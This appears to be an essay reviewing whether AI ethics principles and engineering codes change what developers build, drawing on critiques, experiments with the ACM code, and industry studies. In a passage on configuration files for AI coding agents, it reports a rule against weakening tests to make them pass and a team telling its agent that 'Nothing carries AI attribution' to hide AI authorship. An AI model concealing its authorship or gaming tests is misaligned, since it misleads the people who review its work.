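Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, accepts that principles have done some good in medicine but doubts that AI can repeat the success. He gives four differences:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient loyalty. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders.
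- Medicine has centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor. AI developers come from many fields with no common tradition.
- Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, precedents and peer review.
- A negligent doctor can be sued or lose her licence. A software engineer usually needs no licence, so she has none to lose.

Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on a principle gives no support to the requirements people derive from it, because each step from principle to requirement involves a new decision that needs its own justification. This logical argument is stronger than the comparison with medicine. For example, two governments can both endorse fairness and then buy fall-warning systems that are fair in incompatible senses, so their agreement on the word hides a disagreement about what to build.

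In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues also call principles too broad to guide practice, but their main concern is conflicts between principles. *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*, the Nuffield Foundation's announcement of a related Cambridge report, gives the example of automation that makes life more convenient but undermines people's dignity and self-actualisation. The robot that dresses residents is one such case. Whittlestone and colleagues want researchers to identify these tensions openly and work out how to resolve them in particular cases. They still think it is important to agree on principles as a starting point, so they would accept much of the argument's second premise but reject its conclusion.

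In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022), the harshest of these critics, calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He suggests that hardly anyone could oppose beneficence, but that problems start when people try to define it. The Montréal Declaration, a Canadian set of AI principles, calls for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Yet computing helps people communicate and trade while its emissions harm other creatures. Munn thinks sustainability is no better, since even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable.

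These examples don't show that the principles are meaningless. A duty to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures has a fairly plain meaning, and the problem is that most technology falls short of it. Critics can dispute an oil company's misuse of "sustainable" only because the word means something. Munn calls the principles "isolated" because the industry and its engineering degrees largely ignore ethics, and "toothless" because nobody is punished for ignoring them. Both complaints may be right, but they would apply equally to precise principles.

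### What a code can do without excluding a design

The first premise is too strong, because a reminder can also change what a team builds. The team behind the reading app in ACM's example probably did not deliberately choose tiny instructions over readable ones. A designer who asked whether the app would benefit people with poor sight might have noticed the problem.

Clouser and Gert accept that principles serve as reminders but see little value in this, perhaps because doctors seldom forget their duty to help patients. Munn, however, describes AI development as work in which ethical dilemmas "never even enter the frame". If that's true, a reminder that someone on a software team reads is more useful there than in a hospital.

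Codes also have uses other than guiding design, such as setting an agenda for legislators. Vagueness does little harm to this use, because legislators can add precision later. The EU's expert group published its ethics guidelines in 2019, five years before the AI Act came into force, and Yilma describes such principles as a temporary "way station" to binding law. However, he finds it unclear how much civil society groups' principles have shaped legislation.

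An engineer who objects to a product can cite her professional society's code, which makes her objection harder to dismiss as a personal quirk. Even a vague principle can support her if the product clearly violates it. But a duty to benefit people is less useful to her than a duty to keep them safe, because her manager can usually claim that launching the product sooner will benefit people too.

Vagueness is most harmful when people try to hold a company to its published principles. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. It is easy to check whether a company has kept a promise to delete recordings after 30 days, but a lawyer would struggle to prove that it had broken a promise to benefit humanity.

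Defenders also argue that principles can change a profession's culture. Yilma cites Seger (2022) for the aim of nurturing a culture of responsibility among AI developers. There is a precedent in medicine. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, gave doctors a paternalistic duty to do good and limit harm, and Mittelstadt describes how respect for patients' autonomy later grew. A doctor who has absorbed that principle makes sure her patient understands the operation, while one who hasn't may just collect a signature on the consent form. Both obey the consent rule, and it would be hard to write a rule that captured the difference.

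Critics can reply that medicine didn't change through principles alone. Scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated, led to new laws, and medical boards and courts could punish doctors who ignored the new standards. Yilma expects principles left to the "whim and will" of AI companies to have limited influence. A shared culture probably makes rules work better, but there is little reason to expect an unenforced document to create one.

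### Clauses that do exclude designs

Only some of the code's sentences about benefiting humanity rule anything out. Suppose the care-robot team can make only one improvement before launch. It could halve the robot's response time, which would please the 75 residents who hear well, or add captions for the 25 with severe hearing loss. A competent manager might well choose speed because it would please three times as many people.

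ACM's Principle 1.1, a duty to benefit people, gives priority to the less advantaged when groups' interests conflict. The residents with hearing loss are already less satisfied with their lives, and they can't follow the robot at all without captions, while captions would make the others wait only a few seconds longer. The clause therefore excludes the fast robot without captions, a design that competent people could easily have chosen. It would be less decisive if a faster robot also prevented falls, because ACM doesn't say how much priority the less advantaged should have. That is a real gap in hard cases, but the clause can still settle easier ones.

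*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) requires increased well-being to be a primary criterion of success, which rules out releasing a version of a chatbot simply because users prefer it. Many competent companies choose this way, and in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues it would have favoured the flattering chatbot. The principle doesn't determine which version a company must release, but it does require the company to find out how its users are doing before it decides.

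The heading "Contribute to society and to human well-being", taken alone, would rule out very little that a respectable company wanted to sell. So the second premise is roughly true of the headings but false of some of the guidance beneath them. Critics often discuss the headings. Munn, for instance, works from a list that condenses dozens of principles into five, including "beneficence". Mittelstadt looked at longer texts. He found the ACM and IEEE codes short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms of behaviour, but exempted *Ethically Aligned Design* from his complaint that AI initiatives rarely offer technical definitions.

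### Making a principle definite

The third premise, that no agreed method makes the duties definite, does not account for a well-known proposal by the philosopher Henry Richardson. *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990) describes how to make a principle more definite by adding who must do what, for whom, when, where and how. For example, "benefit residents" might become "before each release, the manufacturer tests whether residents with severe hearing loss can follow every instruction the robot gives".

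Anyone who satisfies the narrower version must thereby satisfy the original, at least in the cases the narrower version covers. "Increase the minutes that residents spend talking to the robot" fails this test as a way of specifying benefit, because a lonely resident might talk to it for hours and be worse off. The narrower version must also cohere with the team's other commitments, and Richardson thought that this coherence is what justifies it.

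Specifying principles can also remove a conflict between them without anyone having to rank them. For example, safety and privacy seem to conflict over a camera in a resident's bedroom. Suppose the team specifies safety as "a nurse learns of any fall within a minute" and privacy as "nobody sees a resident undressing unless she agrees". A sensor that detects falls from vibrations in the floor could satisfy both. If no such sensor works well enough, the team has to weigh one principle against the other. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers follow Beauchamp and Childress's six conditions for such weighing, which include having no morally better alternative, infringing the losing principle as little as possible and treating everyone affected impartially.

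So there is a method for specifying the principles, and IEEE 7000 is a version of it for companies. But critics deny that anyone can use it to distinguish a good specification from a bad one. In Annoni's account of their argument, two people can follow the same procedure, reach opposite conclusions and each claim to have specified the principle properly. A hospital could specify justice in a way that favours its own efficiency. Since each institution adds its own content, nobody can know what "beneficence" requires from one place to the next, and morality is no longer a public set of rules.

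Beauchamp and Childress concede that until someone interprets and specifies their principles, it is "unreasonable to expect more than a classification scheme". But in their view, nobody starts with only the principles. A doctor also has moral intuitions, the law, professional rules and the norms that most people share, and over time she and her colleagues bring these into agreement.

Annoni thinks this explains where the content comes from but not why anyone should obey it. Doctors who agree among themselves may only be entrenching their own view. In his example, mainly doctors drafted and approved the World Medical Association's international code of ethics, which is meant to regulate doctors. He argues that the condition of impartiality doesn't help much because Beauchamp and Childress never define it. Engineers' codes are open to the same objection.

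Gert defined justified conduct using a two-step test. The first step is to describe the case in terms that any moral agent could understand without specialist beliefs. The second is to ask what would happen if everyone knew that people were allowed to act this way in such cases. The conduct is strongly justified if all impartial people would favour allowing it, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they disagree.

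Suppose a company ships care robots without the captions that a quarter of the residents need to understand them, because adding captions would delay the launch by ten weeks. Some impartial people would refuse to allow this, since anyone may lose her hearing. Others would allow it, because three quarters of the residents would get help sooner. By Gert's test the decision is controversial, and the team still has no answer. A systematic theory can therefore leave a designer as undecided as a list of principles does, which weakens the claim that the lack of a theory was the main problem.

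It's also doubtful that a method must produce a single answer. Many different bridges can satisfy the same brief, yet the brief still guides the engineers. Courts have applied the standard of "reasonable care" for generations without a formula, and the standard has become more definite as they decide cases, give reasons and follow earlier decisions. Tom Beauchamp similarly presents principles as a starting point in the Indiana Law Journal and argues that the leading rival approaches are compatible with them.

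Judges have the authority to settle what "reasonable care" means, and they publish their reasons. Engineers have no comparable body to decide what "benefit humanity" means for a care robot, and one manufacturer's value register does not bind other manufacturers. As Mittelstadt suspected, engineers lack institutions more than methods. Yilma likewise calls for a lasting institutional process to clarify the principles and give them legitimacy. One inventory listed 173 sets of AI guidelines in January 2024, and Yilma saw little sign that the people who wrote them talked to one another.

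Other defenders think the principles are vague because the approach is young. Yilma cites Lundgren (2023), a reply to Munn, for the view that the principlist approach is still "methodologically adolescent". On this view, a guideline needs only to be clear enough for someone without training in ethics to judge whether a company has met it, and needn't contain a technical solution. A guideline could require the maker of the fall-warning system to choose a definition of fairness, explain the choice and publish it, without prescribing the definition. Defenders also point out that several of Munn's remedies, such as transparency and audits, are already common in the guidelines he attacks. In the survey by Jobin and colleagues, transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents.

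The point about transparency is fair, though mentioning transparency is not the same as requiring it. Publishing a definition also protects people only if they can act on it. A buyer who dislikes the maker's definition of fairness can choose another product, but a nursing-home resident can't. Munn would add that a company allowed to define its own terms will do so to suit a product it has already designed. A guideline could reduce that risk by requiring the company to commit to a definition before design starts and to let the people affected challenge it.

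### The opposite danger

One response to vague principles is to replace them with numbers. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) argues that the IEEE 7000 series, the EU AI Act and similar texts often lack enforceable controls throughout an AI system's life. He proposes three "gates" at each stage of development. A metric gate sets thresholds for performance and safety, a governance gate checks legal duties and rights, and an eco gate sets budgets for carbon and water. Software could automatically block a release that misses a threshold. Catapang specifies in advance how researchers should test the design, but the paper doesn't present evidence that the gates work.

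Gates would remove most of the blurred boundaries, but a precise rule can still fail to exclude any design. If a company uses 88 gigawatt-hours a year and sets its budget at 200, the rule is clear but changes nothing. Someone has to argue for a lower budget by appealing to a reason such as the harm that emissions do, so the general principle is still needed to justify the number.

Precise rules also miss unforeseen cases. The European standard for robotic mowers sets exact requirements for protecting people, but mowers that presumably met it still cut up hedgehog carcasses. Rules can also give the wrong result in the situations they were written for. Suppose a resident using the dressing robot gets a jumper stuck over her face. She can't ask for help clearly and she is still moving, so under the 30-second rule the robot must not take over. An engineer who remembers that the rule exists to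 protect the resident's independence will see that it needs an exception, but one who knows only the number may record the test as a success.

Critics of principles and critics of precise rules both complain of box-ticking. Munn thinks ambiguous terms let a company claim to follow a principle without thinking about what the principle requires. A detailed checklist allows the same thing, because an employee can tick "stakeholders consulted" after one phone call. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that toolkits for ethical AI tend to be either too general to use or too rigid for particular settings. Engineers therefore need exact rules for ordinary cases and a statement of each rule's purpose, so that they notice when a rule fails.

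### Teaching engineers to apply principles

If specifying a principle takes judgement, training the people who do it may help. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a three-hour course for engineers, reviewers and students. After half an hour of theory, groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on a realistic case. They identify the ethical problems, link each one to a general requirement such as privacy or human oversight, choose practical measures from a suggested list, and look for measures that conflict. Each group then defends its choices to the others.

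In one exercise, a user talking to a chatbot asks for privacy and then reveals that they are panicking. Participants discuss whether the chatbot should alert a parent, teacher or doctor, and whether it should tell the user if it does. In early sessions, participants had trouble linking the problems they had spotted to the general requirements. This gives the critics some support, since people who can recognise a wrong without naming the principle it breaks may not have needed the principle. Prégent and Grinbaum reply that the link helps participants explain why a problem matters and gives people in different professions a common vocabulary.

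They also recognize that their checklist could become a box-ticking exercise, so they deliberately leave it incomplete and have the groups argue about it. This works well in a training room, where a facilitator keeps the argument going, but an engineer using the checklist alone the night before a release has nobody to argue with.

Other recent work aims to go beyond principles. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and draws lessons for software teams that use agents to write code. An agent that adds a feature to an app may also decide how long the app keeps people's data, and a developer may approve the change without noticing that decision. The researchers advise teams to decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a human, to keep the agent's changes small enough to review, and to record who approved what.

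This advice is much more definite than "respect privacy". But a team deciding which choices an agent must refer to a human still needs some idea of which choices matter, and principles are a natural source for that. The researchers' themes also cover transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, the five principles that Jobin and colleagues found most often in AI guidelines. The researchers go beyond principles mainly by adding subjects that the lists left out, such as whether relying on agents weakens developers' own moral judgement, rather than by discarding the lists.

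*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) raises a different objection, that principles written for "AI" encourage people to treat the technology as morally new and in need of new norms. Often new norms aren't needed. For a robot that dresses an old woman, nurses already have detailed norms about knocking, covering her and letting her do what she can. A designer who starts from those norms has much less to specify. She would get less help with a companion chatbot, because no profession has worked out the norms for one.

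### Ethics washing

Some critics suspect that companies like the principles because they are vague. "Ethics washing", by analogy with "greenwashing", means publishing ethical commitments to improve a company's reputation or put off regulation, without changing what the company does. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, writes that companies publish guidelines to "wash away" concerns about their policies. Mittelstadt explains that a code with no enforceable duties attracts developers because signing it requires no sacrifice and can make them look trustworthy straight away.

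Whether a principle is vague is a separate question from whether the company that adopted it is sincere. A company can make an exact promise in bad faith, for example to halve its emissions by a date when all its present managers will have retired. A young engineer can sincerely promise to benefit humanity without knowing what that involves. Making a principle more precise won't make a dishonest company honest, and proof that a company was dishonest wouldn't show that its principle was empty. *Against the Conflation of Corporate Strategy, Ethics, and the Politics of AI* (2023), a reply to van Maanen, asks whether ethics is the problem when technology companies abuse it.

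The two faults are still connected, because vague wording makes insincerity easier. The vagueness may even be intentional. Munn quotes a member of a European expert group who called its guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". But committees also choose vague words for a more innocent reason, which is that general wording may be all that trade unions, companies and governments can agree on.

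Evidence about companies' motives is hard to get. Wilfley and colleagues counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website up to July 2025. Only 16, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times on the site, "risk" 386 times and phrases about benefiting humanity 18 times. The researchers discuss these results in connection with ethics washing. But a company that rarely mentions ethics isn't using the word much to improve its reputation, and claims about safety are often easier to test than claims about ethics. Word counts can show what a company likes to talk about, but they can't show whether it is sincere.

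A company's sacrifices for its principles are better evidence of its commitment than the principles' wording. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review whether its projects broke its AI principles, but according to Munn the council would have had no power to stop a project. A company that takes its principles seriously should be able to name a product that it changed, delayed or dropped because of them, and say what it lost by doing so.

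## Whether codes change what engineers build

If a company named one product it had dropped because of its principles, that would show that a design code can change what engineers build, but not that codes usually do. To find out whether they usually do, researchers have to decide what counts as a change and compare engineers who have a code with similar engineers who don't.

Suppose the care-robot manufacturer adopts the ACM code. Its engineers may learn that the code gives priority to the less advantaged. When asked about an imaginary robot that people with hearing loss can't follow, they may now say they would delay the launch. They may write captions into the real robot's requirements, and the robot that reaches the nursing home may have them. All of these would be effects of the code, but only the last helps the residents. An engineer can know the code well and still ignore it, and the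 company can drop a requirement when money runs out. Effects on finished products are also the hardest to study, because it is much easier to ask engineers what they know than to find out why a product turned out as it did.

### What engineers know

In 2018, the year ACM adopted its present code of ethics, many developers did not know that ACM had one. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) questioned 63 students on a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Only 24 of the students and 39 of the professionals knew about the code. Even so, 59 of the students and 100 of the professionals thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for an organisation's success.

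Awareness of ethics in general seems fairly high now. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Pant and colleagues of 100 AI practitioners, most of whom were familiar with AI ethics but had difficulty applying it. In the survey for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), most respondents rated their own understanding of ethical principles as moderate or good, and many felt a strong personal responsibility for the ethical effects of their work. Because these are self-ratings, a "moderate" understanding could mean that someone has read *Ethically Aligned Design* or only remembers a few news stories about biased software.

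### The experiment with the ACM code

ACM intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions, and McNamara and colleagues believed that nobody had tested whether it is. They first interviewed software engineering researchers about ethical decisions at work, but concluded that people might not remember such decisions or want to discuss them face to face. So they took dilemmas from Stack Exchange, a website where programmers ask each other questions. They sorted 82 posts into six topics, including user data collection, honesty to customers and code quality. They also adapted cases from an experiment on company codes that Cleek and Leonard published in 1998.

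This gave them 21 short cases, or vignettes, which they tested on nine graduate students. They kept 11, mostly preferring cases the students had disagreed on, because people don't need a code when the choice is obvious.

The 63 students and 105 professionals each imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, and told the rest that the ACM code was. Those told about the code saw a short version of it and a link to the full text. For each vignette, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

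McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 vignettes, for either students or professionals. They had tracked the students' use of the website, and the result was the same when they excluded the two who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the background page.

Two of the vignettes resembled real scandals. In one, the developer could write software that cheats an official test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to pollute less during inspections. In the other, the developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took its code home before leaving for a competitor.

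| Said they would | Students shown the code | Students not shown it | Professionals shown the code | Professionals not shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the cheating software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Take the data home | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

Two in five professionals were willing to write the cheating software, which is arguably more worrying than the lack of a difference between the groups. But the vignettes left out a lot of background, and some participants might have preferred an action that wasn't offered.

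### What a null result can show

The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but it was too small to exclude a moderate one. Among professionals, the share willing to write the cheating software was 5 percentage points higher in the group that saw the code, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 points lower to 24 points higher. With groups of about 50, the true difference would have to be roughly 27 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and correcting for the 11 vignettes tested would raise that threshold.

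The researchers had also told the comparison group that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the text of the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. A code might have a larger effect at a company that has never mentioned ethics to its staff, though perhaps a single sentence about ethics would have the same effect there.

A code can also work as a reminder, as it might have for the team behind the reading app with the tiny instructions. A reminder adds little in a vignette, which already points out the dilemma and offers two choices. At work, people may also make a bad decision in small steps. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computing students look for jobs, cites research on how people grow numb to an ethical problem they meet repeatedly, so that many minor wrongs add up to a serious one. Each step toward cheating software, for example,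 might look like an ordinary engine adjustment.

The experiment also could not test the support that Michael Davis thinks a shared code provides, since participants answered an online questionnaire without colleagues who followed the same code and would refuse the same shortcut.

Still, ethical choices were easier in the questionnaire than they are at work. Participants had no deadline or angry manager, and they risked nothing by refusing to write the cheating software. If a few minutes with a code don't change what people say under those conditions, they are unlikely to change what people do under pressure at work. The null result therefore gives companies strong reason to doubt that emailing engineers a code will improve their products.

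The vignette study is much less relevant to the duty to benefit people. Its vignettes mostly concerned honesty, property, data and the quality of work, so they tested the code's prohibitions, and none involved choosing between a useful robot and a trivial one.

McNamara and colleagues did find one difference among the students. None of the 19 who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers suggest that stories about notorious software might influence engineers more than a code does. This is plausible, but they had not randomly assigned anyone to hear the story. Students who follow the news may be more careful people, or may have learned only that Volkswagen got caught. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the professionals' answers can't confirm the idea.

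Seven years later, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a replication, a randomised trial with 225 IT students and professionals, reported in *Codes of ethics in IT*. They presented the 2018 ACM code in multimedia form, then asked participants about ethical dilemmas and their views of their own morals. They too found no evidence that the code changed the answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 19 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, so it could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers describe their intervention as passive and recommend testing more active ways of teaching a code.

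Results from other fields are more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies, mostly of managers and business students, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two in which the code made no significant difference. One of those two was by Cleek and Leonard, whose study design McNamara and colleagues copied. Codes can apparently influence simulated decisions in some settings, but nobody has shown that the ACM code does.

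### From concerns to requirements

For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland interviewed six people at five companies to find out what AI companies were doing about ethics. The companies ranged from a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a vehicle manufacturer with more than 25,000. All six interviewees said that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but all six answered no when asked whether their AI development practices did so.

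IEEE had published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* only that March, so the interviews show the starting point and can't establish whether the document failed. The "no" was also partly a reaction to the word "ethics". The technology chief of one small company avoided the word because everyone "understands in their own way" what it means. The companies did worry about some specific issues the codes cover. All five were concerned about whether their developers could see how a system worked, and three had taken clear action on it.

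The healthcare developer explained that strict regulations already settled most ethical questions, so the company thought about ethics "even less". Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and raises their awareness of them. The interview fits the first claim well, but the second seems doubtful because this developer was describing how rules had replaced thinking. That may be acceptable for patients, who need safe data more than they need a thoughtful developer, though it leaves nobody looking for problems that the rules missed.

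A companion study of three healthcare companies, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), traced the same gap to how companies plan projects. Developers had ethical concerns but no tools for dealing with them. Since ethics wasn't a formal requirement, the concerns went "unaddressed for business reasons".

The Jyväskylä researchers then built a tool. *ECCOLA* (2020) describes it as a deck of 21 cards in eight themes, including data, fairness and well-being. The deck draws mainly on *Ethically Aligned Design* and the EU expert group's guidelines, and its cards contain questions for the team to answer. Many software teams work in "sprints", short cycles that each end with a piece of working software. Before each sprint, the team picks the relevant cards and writes down why it chose them. At the end, it evaluates the actions it planned and revises the deck. A team adding speech to the care robot might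 pick a card on fairness, ask who won't be able to follow what the robot says, and add captions to its list of tasks.

The early evidence for ECCOLA is positive but limited. According to *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021), an initial validation found that the method's cards made developers and product managers pay more attention to ethics, even when nobody enforced their use. That attention may not change what a team builds. *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) adds that nobody had yet analysed the method beyond its own development and validation.

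One project did use the ECCOLA cards to write requirements. Software teams often record what people need in "user stories" of a sentence or two, such as "as a passenger who can't hear announcements, I want to see which gate to go to". *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) describes how researchers used ECCOLA to turn notes from a workshop on passenger flow in a digital terminal project into ethical user stories. ECCOLA is based partly on IEEE's principles, so those principles had some effect on what the project wrote down. But no second team worked from the same notes without the cards, so some of the stories might have appeared anyway. The value-elicitation studies with students have a similar limit, because they count ideas without following any into a product.

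### How things stood by 2025

Companies now have tools for ethics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, companies had made work on it more professional and routine, and toolkits and guidelines were more widely used. Practitioners were also starting to involve users and outside experts. But many still lacked training and support from their organisations, and found that the tools didn't suit their products.

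The review has less evidence on whether any of this improved the products. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only two included a controlled experiment. Interviews can show that a team uses a fairness checklist and what its members think of it, but not what they would have built without it. People who agree to talk about responsible AI also probably care about it more than their colleagues do. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, so the findings may be quite wrong for Chinese or Indian companies.

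Developers use configuration files to give standing instructions to AI coding agents, which write and change software. These files give researchers a record that doesn't depend on self-reports. Gao and colleagues used two language models, checked against human judgements, to search 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects for statements that matched Australia's eight AI ethics principles. They found at least one such statement in 39.4% of the files.

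| Principle | Share of files | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting anything |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Report failures and skipped steps |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Don't weaken a test to make it pass |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the software work with screen readers |
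| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people override the agent's judgements |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Offer options instead of steering the user |
| Human, social and environmental well-being | 0.6% | Limit environmental and financial costs |

The duty to benefit people and the environment comes last. Of 68 files on well-being that the researchers read, 37% were about care for the project's own community of developers, the most common subject. Only 18% were about the well-being of the software's users. Files about users' well-being therefore make up roughly one in a thousand files overall.

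A configuration file mainly tells an agent how to work, so a team that cares about its users may have recorded that concern elsewhere. The common instructions aren't clear evidence that codes influence developers either. A developer who forbids an agent to delete files may only want to avoid losing work, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many of the instructions could just be good engineering. Some teams even used the files to work against a principle. One instructed its agent that "Nothing carries AI attribution", so that other people could not tell that an AI had written the code.

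Nobody has tested whether the agents follow these instructions. This should be easier to test with agents than with people, because a researcher can give an agent the same hundred tasks with and without an instruction about accessibility and compare the software it writes. Gao and colleagues call for benchmarks of this kind.

### What engineers feel able to do

An engineer may know the code, agree with it and still be unable to follow it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* summarises two relevant studies from 2023. David Widder and Dawn Nafus found that software engineers saw the ethical effects of their work as too remote to be their concern, because other people would combine their component with many others before anyone used it. Someone who writes speech software, for example, may not know that it will end up in a care robot. Widder and colleagues found that engineers who had concerns often lacked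 the power to act on them. They were usually concerned about how customers would use the technology, which they could influence much less than its design.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who work on AI against human trafficking, including developers, researchers, police and charity staff. They found plenty of commitment, but ethical concerns were still lost at every stage between noticing a problem and running a finished system.

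Interviewees did not address some concerns. One investigator looked for signs of trafficking by linking visa categories, travel histories and financial records. When the interviewer asked whether data about people's backgrounds could lead to racial profiling, the investigator had nothing to say.

In other cases people saw a problem but decided that something else mattered more. An intelligence specialist thought that protecting data above all else got in the way of rescuing victims. A developer of software that rates the risk of trafficking in companies' supply chains said, "we still need to drive revenue first". An adviser said that charities had commercial pressures too, since their real customers are their donors, not the people they help.

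People who wanted to act could not always do so. A researcher building a tool to detect forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with its future users, but the fellowship provided neither the money nor the contacts, and the researcher lost motivation. Another developer argued that ethics is the responsibility of whoever applies a technology, not whoever creates it.

Even a completed design could go unused. One participant proposed a way of assessing vulnerability that, unlike the usual categories, recognised that men could be highly vulnerable, but few people adopted it. Another described tools that organisations abandoned after staff left.

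Two projects did much better. The designers of a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they built it without user accounts, added a quick-exit button, and made each conversation reset after two hours of inactivity. The makers of a screening tool for workers left out photographs that frontline staff wanted, because the photographs could put the workers in danger. These decisions came from thinking carefully about what could happen to a particular person. Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not trace either project's decisions to a published code.

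In their account, people could act on a concern when they had enough time, experience of more than one kind of work, and a mandate that outlasted the project. A researcher in an international organisation could refuse to give the police data about victims because protecting victims was the unit's official job. A researcher with the same concerns in an investigative unit might have had to hand the data over.

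The interviews are good evidence of how concerns get lost, but not of how often. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not watch anyone at work or speak to survivors, and they found most of the 14 participants through their own contacts or other participants. Participants may also remember the photographs they left out more readily than the shortcuts they took.

In *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), nine practitioners discussing bias in AI also described organisations that put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection and rarely enforced ethical standards. Several would have welcomed regulation like the EU AI Act, because without it they had to justify work on fairness to managers concerned with deadlines and budgets.

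### How far the codes have spread

None of this research gives the number of IEEE 7000 projects, CertifAIEd certificates or purchase contracts that require either one. Projects would be hard to count, because a company may use IEEE 7000 without telling anyone. The published cases, such as the telemedicine company and UNICEF's Yoma, show that some organisations have tried the method, but not how many have.

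Certificates should be easier to count, since an outside assessor has to decide on each one. But a large number of certificates would not by itself show that the programme had changed what companies build, because a company whose product already met the criteria could get one without changing anything. To measure the programme's effect, an assessor would have to record what each company changed in order to pass. Purchase contracts are more promising as evidence, because a supplier that loses a sale for lack of a value register has an obvious reason to start one.

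LRN, a firm that sells ethics and compliance services, found content on AI risks in 15% of the corporate codes of conduct it surveyed in 2025, up from 5% in 2023, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Companies write these codes for their own employees, and they may tell staff not to paste customers' data into a chatbot, which has little to do with designing a robot that improves people's lives. The other 85% of codes had no content on AI risks, so most of the companies that wrote them probably had not adopted a demanding outside standard for designing AI.

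### Why the effects are so hard to find

Vague wording explains some of the evidence, as critics of the codes would expect. Developers who all understand "ethics" differently are unlikely to write the same requirements, or any. But vagueness can't explain the answers about cheating software. Professionals who saw the ACM code were no less willing to deceive an official test than those who didn't, even though the code requires honesty and no reasonable reading of it allows such deception.

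Lack of training better explains why some concerns never occur to anyone, such as profiling, which the investigator did not mention. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) offers limited support for this explanation. People trained in computing ethics had a stronger sense of personal effectiveness, roughly the belief that they can make a difference (regression coefficient 0.30). The link between training and valuing the perspectives of marginalised people was much weaker (0.08) and not statistically significant. Confident people may be more likely to take such courses, so the training may not have caused the difference. It is also doubtful whether people who feel effective are effective, and the researcher with the tool for detecting forced labour may be an example of someone who was not.

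Incentives and lack of authority are the explanations that best fit the interviews. The healthcare companies left concerns unaddressed for business reasons, and the engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues had little say over how customers used their work. At Volkswagen, according to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers complained to managers about the cheating devices but did not go to the authorities. More ethics lessons would probably not have helped these engineers, who already saw that the devices were wrong and needed someone with the power to stop the project.

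Yet neither incentives nor authority can easily explain the results of the two experiments, because participants could choose whatever they liked without penalty. The most likely explanation is that reading a code once does little to change anyone's judgement, and that engineers whose judgement is already good often lack the time or power to act on it. If so, a company that only trains its engineers will frustrate more of them, because they still won't be able to act on what they learn. Engineers who are given a veto but no training will seldom think to use it.

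A trial inside companies could test whether codes change what engineers build. A large company with 80 product teams could randomly give 20 of them training in a code, 20 a colleague with the authority to delay a release, 20 both and 20 neither. Outsiders who didn't know which teams had received what could then examine the finished products, for example to see whether people with hearing loss can use them. With 80 teams, the trial would reliably detect an effect of training only if it changed the share of products that pass by about 30 percentage points or more. Detecting a smaller effect would require several companies to take part, and they would have to agree in advance to publish the results.
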